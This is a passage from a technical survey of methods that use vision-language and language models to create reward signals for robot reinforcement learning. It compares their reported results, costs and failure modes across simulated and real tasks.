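Later tests gave less consistent results. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, reran RL-VLM-F with GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 training steps and only 728 comparisons. It succeeded 92% of the time at opening a drawer, 39% at closing a door and 28% at pressing a button. An oracle baseline, presumably trained with the simulator's own reward, scored 86%, 100% and 88% on the same tasks. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before the VLMs gave useful labels.

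*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model InternVL3-78B on six Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F averaged 65% success, and a plain similarity score from BLIP-2 averaged 15%. A related method averaged only 51% even with labels from the true reward, so wrong labels cannot be the only reason agents failed.

### Similar images are the hard ones

Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs by how much they differed in true progress. As the difference grew, the VLM gave more correct labels and fewer wrong or undecided ones. Wu and colleagues measured the same effect in five newer VLMs, using frames from one demonstration of each of four tasks. Their prompt encouraged the models to decline to answer when unsure.

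| Frames between the two images | Undecided | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

These figures are probably better than they would be during training. A later frame in a demonstration nearly always shows more progress, but two images from an agent that is still learning can look very different without either being closer to the goal.

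The order of the images can also influence the VLM's answer. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed each pair in both orders to Ovis2, a VLM with 16 billion parameters. On four Meta-World tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. If the order is random, this bias doesn't favour any particular image, but it makes many labels uninformative and reduces the differences in learned reward between images.

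### Ratings of single images

A VLM can judge images one at a time if the scale is coarse enough. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate images or short sequences, for example as bad, average or good. With ratings, every query produces a label, and the reward network learns scores that fall within the range for each rating. Two or three rating levels worked better than four on both tasks where they compared them.

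Early in training, almost everything the agent does is bad, so the network can learn to predict "bad" for every image. Luu and colleagues therefore made sure each training batch had examples of every rating, and gave rare ratings more weight. To limit the effect of wrong ratings, they replaced the logarithmic loss with the sum of absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the network gives the VLM's rating a probability of 1%, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the absolute loss is 1.98 and cannot exceed 2. Replacing the loss improved results more than any other change.

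With equal numbers of queries, the method, called ERL-VLM, beat the other VLM-based rewards on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. It had little advantage over RL-VLM-F at opening a drawer in Meta-World, where policies used exact states. The gap was much larger in ALFRED, a simulated home where the policy received camera images and the robot's pose. Each task there allowed only 75 queries, and RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. ERL-VLM also beat ALFRED's own sparse reward at picking up objects and putting them in place. Ratings may not account for all of ERL-VLM's gain over RL-VLM-F, since some of the goal texts differed between the two methods.

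Luu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F's original tests and got similar results for the drawer and the cube but lower success with the ball. In their rerun, CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than Wang and colleagues had reported.

### Absolute and relative rewards in VLM-AR3L

RL-VLM-F gives each image a single score, which assumes that images can be ranked from worst to best. Chen and colleagues built a small counterexample called RingWorld, where the agent must keep moving clockwise around a loop. After a full lap the agent is back where it started, so no score of single images can rise at every step, and agents trained on such a score failed.

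Their method, VLM-AR3L, uses the same VLM labels to train a second network that compares two images. During policy training, this network estimates the probability that the current image is better than the one 16 steps earlier, then repeats the estimate with the images in the opposite order. The relative reward is 1 if both estimates give the current image more than a 50% chance of being better, −1 if both give it less than 50%, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the network gives the current image a 60% chance and then, after the swap, gives the earlier image 45%, the relative reward is 1. If it instead gives the earlier image 60% after the swap, the estimates conflict and the relative reward is 0. The agent receives the average of the relative reward and the single-image score.

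Unlike potential-based shaping, the relative reward need not cancel out when the agent returns to its starting state. An agent could therefore collect reward forever by repeating a loop in which the network wrongly scores every step as progress.

Policies that used exact states reached 100% success on CartPole, the rope task, the water task and the three arm tasks, whether they were trained with VLM-AR3L, RL-VLM-F or hand-designed rewards. The methods' results differed in Minecraft, where the policy received only camera images. The table gives success rates in percent.

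| Task | VLM-AR3L | RL-VLM-F | Hand-designed dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85 | 53 | 99 | 84 |
| Milk a cow | 95 | 50 | 38 | 37 |
| Shear a sheep | 70 | 47 | 67 | 47 |
| Hunt a cow | 52 | 29 | 58 | 15 |

VLM-AR3L beat RL-VLM-F on all four tasks. It clearly beat the hand-designed reward only at milking; its three-point lead at shearing is negligible. Each rate comes from testing the best saved policy from each of three training runs for only five episodes, so the rates are imprecise and probably too high for every method.

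### Using the comparisons as a shaping potential

Müller and Kudenko train a preference network r as in RL-VLM-F but use its output as a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 σ(r(s)), with Φ(s) = 0 in terminal states

The function σ maps the output to between 0 and 1, and the factor 0.9 keeps the potential Φ below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent receives the simulator's sparse reward plus a shaping term built from Φ. The shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged (see the first section), even while Φ changes as the network learns.

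With this protection, Müller and Kudenko could use VLMs small enough to run on a single GPU. Label accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Always choosing the image in the same position would give about 50%. The policies took exact states as input.

They added the same sparse reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. Both methods did similarly well on the window and microwave tasks, but RL-VLM-F's reward interfered with learning to press a button, operate a stove burner and use a light switch. The shaped reward improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the drawer and the door, where the labels were no better than chance. Agents learned the button task faster with the shaped reward than with the hand-designed dense reward, but the hand-designed reward was better for the drawer and the door.

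Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM's labels with labels from the simulator and flipped a fixed share of them. More accurate labels led to faster learning. But even with every label flipped, agents eventually learned to open the door and outperformed those with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even when it was misleading. Outperforming a sparse reward is therefore weak evidence that a VLM's labels are informative.

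They also found no improvement from the absolute loss, which conflicts with Luu and colleagues' use of it as a remedy for wrong labels. They suspect that it helps less when the errors come from the vision-language model's preference for the second image.

### Asking fewer questions

With InternVL3-78B, each comparison took about 30 seconds. In Wu and colleagues' tests, RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 comparisons, or 13.6 hours, to reach 30% success at opening a drawer, and 55.5% of the answers were undecided. SPEAR trains a small network to predict the probability that the VLM's answer will be decisive. It multiplies this probability by the information the answer is expected to provide, then selects varied pairs with high products. SPEAR reached the same success rate with 960 comparisons in 9.1 hours. The number of usable answers fell only from 729 to 676, so most of the reduction came from avoiding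 comparisons that would have been undecided.

Katkuri and colleagues tried to get more information from each query by asking the VLM to rank three to five images, but found no reliable advantage over comparing pairs. When they asked for only one ranking of three images per round, the number of VLM calls fell from RL-VLM-F's 1,456 to 182, and success at opening the drawer was 49% instead of 92%. Success ranged from 0% to 85% across the five runs with rankings, and even this difference from RL-VLM-F was not statistically significant.

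Another option is to have an embedding model label the easy pairs. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri et al., 2026) labels pairs with LIV, the embedding model trained to show progress, and checks each label against the reward network's prediction. The program keeps a label if the two roughly agree and flips it if the network gives it a probability below about 0.1%. The VLM labels only some of the remaining pairs, and its labels also help to correct LIV. On a few Meta-World tasks, this method matched or beat RL-VLM-F while using half as many VLM comparisons. LIV takes less than 0.009 seconds to label a pair, compared with about 5 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

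The full SPEAR method averaged 88.9% on the six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. Part of this gain comes from a rough starting reward, a program that a VLM writes to bring the arm near the object before the comparisons take over. Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, without training in simulation. With 500 to 720 comparisons per task, the arm learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. A person had to put the objects back after every episode.

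## Turning the task text into a program that computes the reward

RL-VLM-F trained a network on a VLM's answers and then used it to score every image. A language model can instead write the reward as a program that people can read and that takes little compute to run. The earliest programs used exact positions and speeds from a simulator, so they are state-based rewards, while later ones take their inputs from images. Comparing the two kinds helps separate mistakes in interpreting the task text from mistakes in interpreting the images.

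### Text2Reward's reward code

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal and a description of the simulator as Python classes, which list the variables the reward code may use. GPT-4 returned a function that computes a dense reward from these variables. The system then ran the function and sent any error message back to GPT-4, which reduced the share of faulty code from 10% to almost zero.

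On 13 of 17 simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better. On four tasks they learned faster or succeeded more often. The comparison slightly favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm for them. Simulated robots trained on the generated code also learned six movements that had no expert-written reward, such as a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100% by the researchers' own judgement.

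After each training run, a person could watch the robot and ask for changes in plain words. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't say which way up it should be, so a viewer added the orientation and GPT-4 rewrote the code. For stacking cubes, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had also received an expert's code for a similar task. Without the expert's code, the comments helped less.

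### Eureka's search through reward functions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the human viewer with statistics from training. (Ma and Liang also worked on LIV.) One round of their method goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the source code that defines the simulator's variables, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one and measures the policy's true reward.
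3. It takes the best function and lists how each of its terms, and the true reward, changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives this list and writes 16 revised functions for the next round.

A search has five rounds and needs 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs per task. When GPT-4 received only the true reward, without the history of each reward term, average scores on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

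One published example rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation:

r = 0.5 r_rotation + 0.3 r_distance − 0.2 p

The first term grows as the object approaches the target orientation, and the second as the fingertips approach the object. The last is a penalty for spinning at a speed ω above 0.5:

p = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

This penalty works backward. It is 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.12 for spinning at 0.6 but only about 0.0001 for spinning at 2. A person can find the mistake by reading the code, without training anything. The search may keep the mistake because it selects functions only by the true reward of the resulting policies.

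Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. The paper reports that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, but this figure apparently includes ties, since it equals those 24 of 29 tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%. Some of the lead may come from the amount of search, since Eureka picked the best of many candidates using the same measure that later scored them.

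Exact state and a newer language model don't guarantee a good reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, reran Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 17 tasks. Eureka's scores rose early and then levelled off, and on one catching task they dropped sharply after a strong first round. For stacking blocks with two hands, Eureka's policies scored 0.12 out of 1. Liu and colleagues' method raised this to 0.31 by storing useful reward terms for reuse and returning to the previous version after a bad round. Their method averaged 0.71 over ten two-handed tasks, compared with 0.66 for Eureka, but came first on only two of them.

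### What a camera does not supply

This kind of code needs a named variable for everything it mentions, such as the object's rotation or the position of each fingertip, but a camera provides only pixels. Xie and colleagues state that their reward "does not need to handle perception". When they moved two of their policies to a real robot arm, they needed a depth camera and a separate image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were, because the policies also took exact states as input.

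Eureka's search also needs a true reward, but a person's written comments can replace it. Ma and colleagues used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait to the one the automatic search produced, although the resulting gait was slower.

In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a photograph with numbered points marked on the objects, and GPT-4o wrote code that calculates the target coordinates of those points. The robot then trained in a simulated copy of the scene, built from 3D scans, with a reward for moving the points to those coordinates.

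When GPT-4o specified the target with points visible in the image, the success rate for placing a shoe on a rack was 78% in simulation. When it wrote the target as object positions and angles instead, success fell to 35%. With targets chosen by people, both formats reached about 94%. The learning algorithm could therefore use either format, but GPT-4o was much better at specifying targets with points.

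### Checks that run on images in VLM-CaR

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reward code that reads images. Their method, VLM-CaR, starts from a picture of the initial scene and one of the goal. GPT-4 infers the task description from these pictures instead of getting it from a user, and divides the task into subtasks. It then writes scripts that find the relevant objects and check whether each subtask is complete.

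In DoorKey, the grid world with a key and a locked door, the scripts recognise objects by colour and number of corners. The agent is a red triangle, and the key is a yellow shape with more than four corners. The first subtask is complete when the key disappears from the image, and the second when the door's outline changes from nearly square to a narrower rectangle.

GPT-4 often got these scripts wrong at first. Venuto and colleagues tested them on two recordings of an expert and 100 of random behaviour. GPT-4 had to try again unless every check passed in the expert's recordings and rarely passed in the random ones. The door check failed four times before it passed, and the script for finding an M-shaped object failed 11 times. Random recordings can expose checks that pass by accident, but a trained agent may reach situations that random movement never produces.

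A person then combined the scripts into a reward for each completed subtask, which the agent received in addition to the environment's sparse reward. This agent learned the larger version of DoorKey, while an agent with only the sparse reward did not. The policy's observations covered a limited area around the agent. The added reward also generally improved success when a simulated arm had to push or slide a cube, but the experiments did not compare it with a hand-designed dense reward.

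The scripts depend on objects having distinct colours and shapes. Shadows and overlapping objects cause errors, and in Meta-World the robot is nearly the same colour as the objects it handles. Choi and colleagues' later method for DoorKey recognised subgoals with CLIP instead of colour and shape rules, but it needed 40 labelled images.

### A two-step task in a reward machine

In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the order of the steps as a reward machine, a small automaton whose states record which steps the agent has completed. Each transition between states has a condition and a reward, and a VLM decides from images which conditions hold.

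Take the task of opening a drawer that is locked at the start. The machine has three states:

- Locked: when the drawer is unlocked, move to Unlocked and pay 0.
- Unlocked: when the drawer is open, move to Done and pay 1. If someone locks it again, return to Locked.
- Done: if the drawer closes, return to Unlocked and pay −1.

With perfect labels, a program would simply follow the transitions. But the VLM, Gemma-4-31B, makes mistakes. Its measured precision and recall imply that it called the drawer open in about a third of the frames in which it was closed. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief b, a probability for each state of the machine, and updates it after every frame:

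b_new(u′) ∝ Σ_u b_old(u) Σ_L P(L | u) · [u leads to u′ under L] · P(L̃ | L)

Here L is the set of conditions that really hold, L̃ is the set the VLM reports, and the bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. P(L̃ | L) comes from the VLM's error rates. The language model can also supply P(L | u), which describes what is physically plausible in each state. For instance, a locked drawer can't open, so a report of "open" can't move the belief straight from Locked to Done.

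Suppose the VLM outputs "unlocked" for 98% of unlocked frames and 1% of locked ones, and "open" for 90% of open frames and 33% of closed ones. Each possible change has a probability of 0.005 at each step, the value Parac and colleagues use for this environment.

| Frame | VLM's labels | Locked | Unlocked | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | locked, open | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | unlocked, closed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
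| 3 | unlocked, closed | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 4 | unlocked, open | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 8 | unlocked, open (fifth time in a row) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In frame 2, the explanation that the drawer is still locked has weight 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.67 = 0.0067. The explanation that it has just been unlocked has weight 0.005 × 0.98 × 0.67 = 0.0033, or a third of the total. A second matching frame makes it nearly certain that the drawer is unlocked.

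The reward is the change in the expected total of the machine's outputs so far. In this example, that is the change in the probability of Done, so the first "open" label gives a reward of about 0.015 instead of 1.

The update assumes that mistakes in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames look alike. In this environment the VLM also labelled only every tenth frame and a program filled in the rest, so one wrong answer could produce several wrong labels in a row. In the example, five in a row are enough to make Done the most likely state.

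### A small classifier in place of the VLM

Querying a VLM at every step of reinforcement learning would take too much compute. Parac and colleagues instead have the VLM label a fixed set of recordings once, then train a small image classifier to reproduce the labels. In a simple grid world, agents trained for 10 million steps with this classifier did as well as agents using one trained on true labels.

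Distilling the labels this way can remove random mistakes but not consistent ones. Accuracy at recognising an open drawer rose from 75% for the VLM to 82% for the classifier. For a fully open window it stayed at 58% to 59%, below the 64% that always answering "not open" would achieve.

### Image labels against true labels

Parac and colleagues also ran RM-VLM with true labels from the simulator, which directly tests how much performance is lost by reading pixels instead. The policies learned from recorded behaviour and took images and the belief as input. The table shows success rates in percent. The first results column gives the better of two methods that use the VLM to judge the whole task.

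| Task | VLM judges whole task | Machine follows VLM labels directly | Machine with belief | Machine with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |
| Pick up three balls in order, never a box | 18 | 55 | 56 | 58 |

The VLM's image labels did as well as true labels on every task except closing and locking, which depends on recognising a closed drawer and window. On that task, a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the VLM labels. Splitting the task into simple visual questions clearly helped, since the same VLM gave much worse rewards when it judged the whole task.

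Several features of the test made it easier. Imitating the recordings was enough to open the drawer and window in 60% of attempts. Computing the belief also requires the VLM's error rates, which the researchers measured on recordings with true labels. Finally, they trained the policies with reward machines written by experts rather than generated from the task text. This probably mattered little, because Gemma-4-31B wrote an equivalent machine from the text in 114 of 120 attempts.

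### Rewarding DINO learns to rank states

A network can also learn from existing reward formulas and then score images. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) does this with hand-designed, state-based rewards from 24 Meta-World tasks. An image encoder, DINOv3, processes two camera views, and a text encoder processes the goal. Both encoders stay fixed while a small network that combines their outputs trains on pairs of states. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, but the reward formula, rather than a VLM, determines which state is better. The network's scores only have to put the states in the right order.

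On new recordings of the training tasks, the network ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the two true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. It did worse on larger differences, partly because an object slipping from the gripper changes the reward a lot but the image very little. Rewording the goal hardly affected accuracy.

The agreement did not extend reliably to closing a drawer, a task absent from training, although training included opening one. Accuracy on pairs fell from 93% to 51%, close to guessing, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the formula for closing the drawer, which is nearly all-or-nothing, while the network gives graded scores. On recordings of an expert, tau fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

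They then used the score as a shaping potential alongside a sparse success reward on eight of the training tasks. The sparse reward alone was enough for some tasks, but most needed either this shaping or the hand-designed dense reward. Neither was enough for the assembly task. The policies took exact object states as input, so only the reward depended on images. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not strictly hold here, because two different states can produce the same image.

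### Undesired events, ordered steps, inspection and cost

Code over simulator variables can penalise anything the simulator measures, including quantities that a single image doesn't show, such as spin. RM-VLM turns "never pick up a box" into a transition to a rejecting state, which ends the episode and any chance of further reward. The agent therefore can't make up for the violation with progress elsewhere, which would be possible if the reward were a weighted sum. VLM-CaR's checks detect only completed subtasks. Rewarding DINO can learn a penalty only if the original formula contains one and its effect is visible.

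A function of the current state can't check the order of steps unless the state records what happened earlier. VLM-CaR stores which subtasks are complete and checks them in sequence. A reward machine can also represent loops and steps that may happen in either order, but an early mistake affects everything after it. When Parac and colleagues randomly flipped 2% of the labels in a task with six ordered visits, a machine that followed the labels directly ended up in the wrong state in 46% of episodes. Agents using that machine succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 79% for agents that used the belief. *ARM-FM* (2025) also generates reward machines from language, but its conditions are code written from the environment's source, which avoids such visual errors when the source is available.

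A person can read the code from Text2Reward, Eureka and VLM-CaR line by line. In RM-VLM, a person can read the order of the steps but has to check the visual judgements against labelled images. Rewarding DINO's network can't be read, so a person can find its mistakes only by testing it.

Eureka requires the most setup, at 80 training runs per search, but its finished code runs quickly. VLM-CaR needed only a 20-dollar monthly GPT-4 subscription and some manual work. Labelling the drawer and window recordings for RM-VLM took about 70 GPU-hours, but the same labels served all four tasks in that environment. Training each policy then took about four GPU-hours. Rewarding DINO encodes two images at every step, but its image encoder has only 21 million parameters.

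## Reward models trained on robot videos and instructions

Rewarding DINO needed a hand-designed reward formula for every training task. Such formulas rarely exist for real robots, but laboratories have recorded about a million demonstrations, each with a written instruction. The reward models of 2025 and 2026 learn from these recordings to score a video against an instruction, including instructions they were not trained on.

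The usual training label is a progress score that requires no manual annotation. If a video of T frames shows a robot completing a task, frame t gets a score of t/T. This label always rises over the video, so a model can learn to output a rising score regardless of what the robot does. Another problem is that nearly all recordings show successes, whereas a robot that is still learning mostly fails. The models differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

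### ReWiND plays successful videos backward

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, built their reward model on two frozen encoders. DINOv2 turns each camera frame into an embedding, and MiniLM turns the instruction into another. The two encoders learned separately, so the cosine similarity between their embeddings would mean nothing. Instead, a small transformer takes the instruction and all frames so far and predicts progress. It learns from three kinds of example:

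- A video with its own instruction, where the label for frame t is t/T.
- A video with the instruction of another task, where every label is 0.
- A rewound video, which runs forward to a random frame and then backward for a few frames, with falling labels.

Suppose a 10-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. Playing its first six frames forward and then three backward gives nine frames with the labels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3. The result looks like a robot that grasps the cup and drops it. A model that only counted frames would label the last frame 0.9 instead of 0.3.

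A transformer normally receives a position code with each frame, because it otherwise has little information about the order of the frames. Order matters here, since pushing and pulling a drawer can produce the same images in opposite order. But if every frame has a code, the model can predict the label in an ordinary demonstration from the code alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a code only to the first frame, which marks where the video starts.

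The model was trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. A language model wrote paraphrases of the Meta-World instructions. The table shows two kinds of rank correlation on 17 unseen Meta-World tasks. The first is between the score and time in successful videos, and the second is between the score and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts.

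| Model | Successful videos | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| VLC, trained to score later frames higher | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Adding positional encodings to every frame improved the scores on successes but made the model worse at recognising failures, as one would expect if it partly relied on elapsed time. VLC tracked time fairly well in successful videos but put the attempts in slightly the wrong order. Good scores on demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful for reinforcement learning.

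The policy first learned from the Meta-World demonstrations, labelled with ReWiND's rewards, and then practised each new task. At every step it received the predicted progress as a reward, plus a bonus when a separate signal indicated success. Its inputs were camera images, the gripper's position and the instruction. After 100,000 steps on eight unseen tasks, it succeeded 79% of the time, while policies trained with VLC succeeded about 40% of the time and those trained with the success bonus alone almost never did. The researchers chose tasks on which the initial policy already behaved reasonably, and they did not compare ReWiND with Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward.

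On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with VLC raised it from 8% to 10%. A person reset the scene and reported successes. ReWiND did not help when the initial policy confidently carried out the wrong task.

### Progress scores from a general VLM

A general VLM can also estimate progress without training on robot videos. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a completion percentage for each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. The paper's method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames so that position no longer predicts progress. It shows the first frame separately, because shuffled frames of a drawer opening could equally show it closing.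 ReWiND's single position code follows the same idea.

On one large robot dataset, GVL's percentages had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true order of the frames. When Gemini scored the frames one at a time, the correlation was −0.08. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, GVL's median correlation was only 0.12, though one worked example in the prompt raised it to 0.37.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues then used GVL to weight demonstrations for imitation, so that a policy copied an action more strongly if progress rose after it. This helped on four of seven real tasks, made no difference on one and hurt two. Success at opening a drawer fell from 6 in 10 to 4 in 10. The two tasks that got worse also had the lowest correlations, probably because the overhead camera did not show their progress clearly.

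GVL works much less well with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the difficulty lay in writing accurate numbers rather than in processing the video. Their prompt presents the video so far, states that it completes the instruction, and asks whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

r_t = ln P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

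If this probability rises from 1% to 20%, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the reward had a rank correlation of 0.94 with time on successful videos, compared with 0.32 for GVL on the same model. At the end of a successful video, the reward averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one (probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%).

Weighting demonstrations with TOPReward improved imitation on all six real tasks that Chen, Harrison and colleagues tried. For picking up a cube, successes rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. Weighting demonstrations is an easier use of a reward than reinforcement learning, because the policy only chooses among actions that people demonstrated and cannot search for others that the reward wrongly scores highly.

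### RoboReward makes failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to give each episode a single grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose five grades after comparing types of reward on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a model's yes-or-no judgements of success did much worse than those trained on its progress scores. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and both came close to the simulator's true success signal. More accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

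Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment and showed only successes. Lee and colleagues created failures from them in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction:

1. A VLM describes the video in detail.
2. A language model writes other instructions that the same behaviour would fulfil only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" is partly fulfilled, because the robot did move the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" is not fulfilled at all.
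3. A VLM checks the grade against written criteria and rejects doubtful examples.

The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early. The researchers also added RoboArena, a set of real policy evaluations with natural failures and human scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 graded examples.

The table shows the average error of the smaller model in grades, first on the whole benchmark and then on the RoboArena part.

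| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any created failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The created failures greatly reduced the overall error but did not help on RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with natural failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's training examples, all from one type of robot, cover too few situations. That may be right, but the other failures in the benchmark came from the same process as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that created failures teach a model to recognise natural ones on other robots.

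The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every grade. Of the 22 models tested, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.851. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906. Newer models have since replaced the general models tested. Errors varied widely between robots, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 grades on average for one two-armed robot.

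### Model grades against human rewards on a real arm

Lee and colleagues also compared RoboReward with rewards given by a person. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it on a real robot arm for 6,000 steps per task. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
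|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved both policies. It led to five fewer successes than the human reward on the first task and two fewer on the second, but with 20 trials these differences could be due to chance. The human reward gave the best results even though it carried less information per episode, with two possible values instead of five. Accurate judgement may therefore matter more than partial credit once the initial policy succeeds occasionally.

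### Robometer compares videos it cannot grade

It is hard to assign a progress label to a failed attempt. If a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and then drops it, neither 0 nor 0.8 is obviously right for the last frame. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling only which of two videos fulfils the instruction better.

Robometer adds three output heads to the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. After each frame of the first of two videos, one head predicts progress and another predicts whether the task is complete. Both heads use only the current and earlier frames, so they can reward a robot while it acts. The third head processes both videos together and predicts which is better, whereas the Bradley-Terry comparisons in RL-VLM-F subtract two separate scores.

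The training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. Each pair of videos shows a better and a worse attempt at the same task, two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, or a normal and a rewound video. A failed attempt without a progress label can still serve as the worse video in a pair.

Liang and colleagues tested the result on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The first column is the correlation between score and time in successful videos. The second measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

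| Model | Successful videos | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Adding comparisons and failures doubled the second score but barely changed the first, which again shows how little successful videos reveal. TOPReward did far worse here than in Chen, Harrison and colleagues' tests, where its progress scores were slightly better than Robometer's. Each method did best on its own developers' videos, so neither comparison shows which is more accurate in general.

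The reinforcement learning experiments started from π0, a general robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction. In at most 45 minutes, Robometer raised π0's success on a real task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Robometer's success head also ended the episodes, so a person only had to reset the objects. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake.

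Robometer also beat sparse rewards. On two simulated tasks that agents eventually learn almost perfectly from a sparse reward, agents trained with Robometer learned two to four times faster. On a real arm, where policies learned from a fixed mix of good and poor recordings, Robometer's success rates were on average 2.4 times those of the best alternative. The alternatives included the sparse reward.

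### Large Reward Models score single frames

*Large Reward Models* trains three separate versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. One chooses which of two frames is closer to the goal, another estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. All three learn from the time order of recordings and write their answers as text. The progress model takes about 0.4 seconds per answer, so the policy keeps the same reward for ten steps. The comparison model takes about seven seconds because it describes the physical differences first.

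The paper tests these rewards by improving π0.5, the successor to π0, with PPO in the ManiSkill simulator. The policy receives camera images and the instruction. The table shows success rates on tasks the reward models were not trained on.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
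| Robometer | 57.4% |
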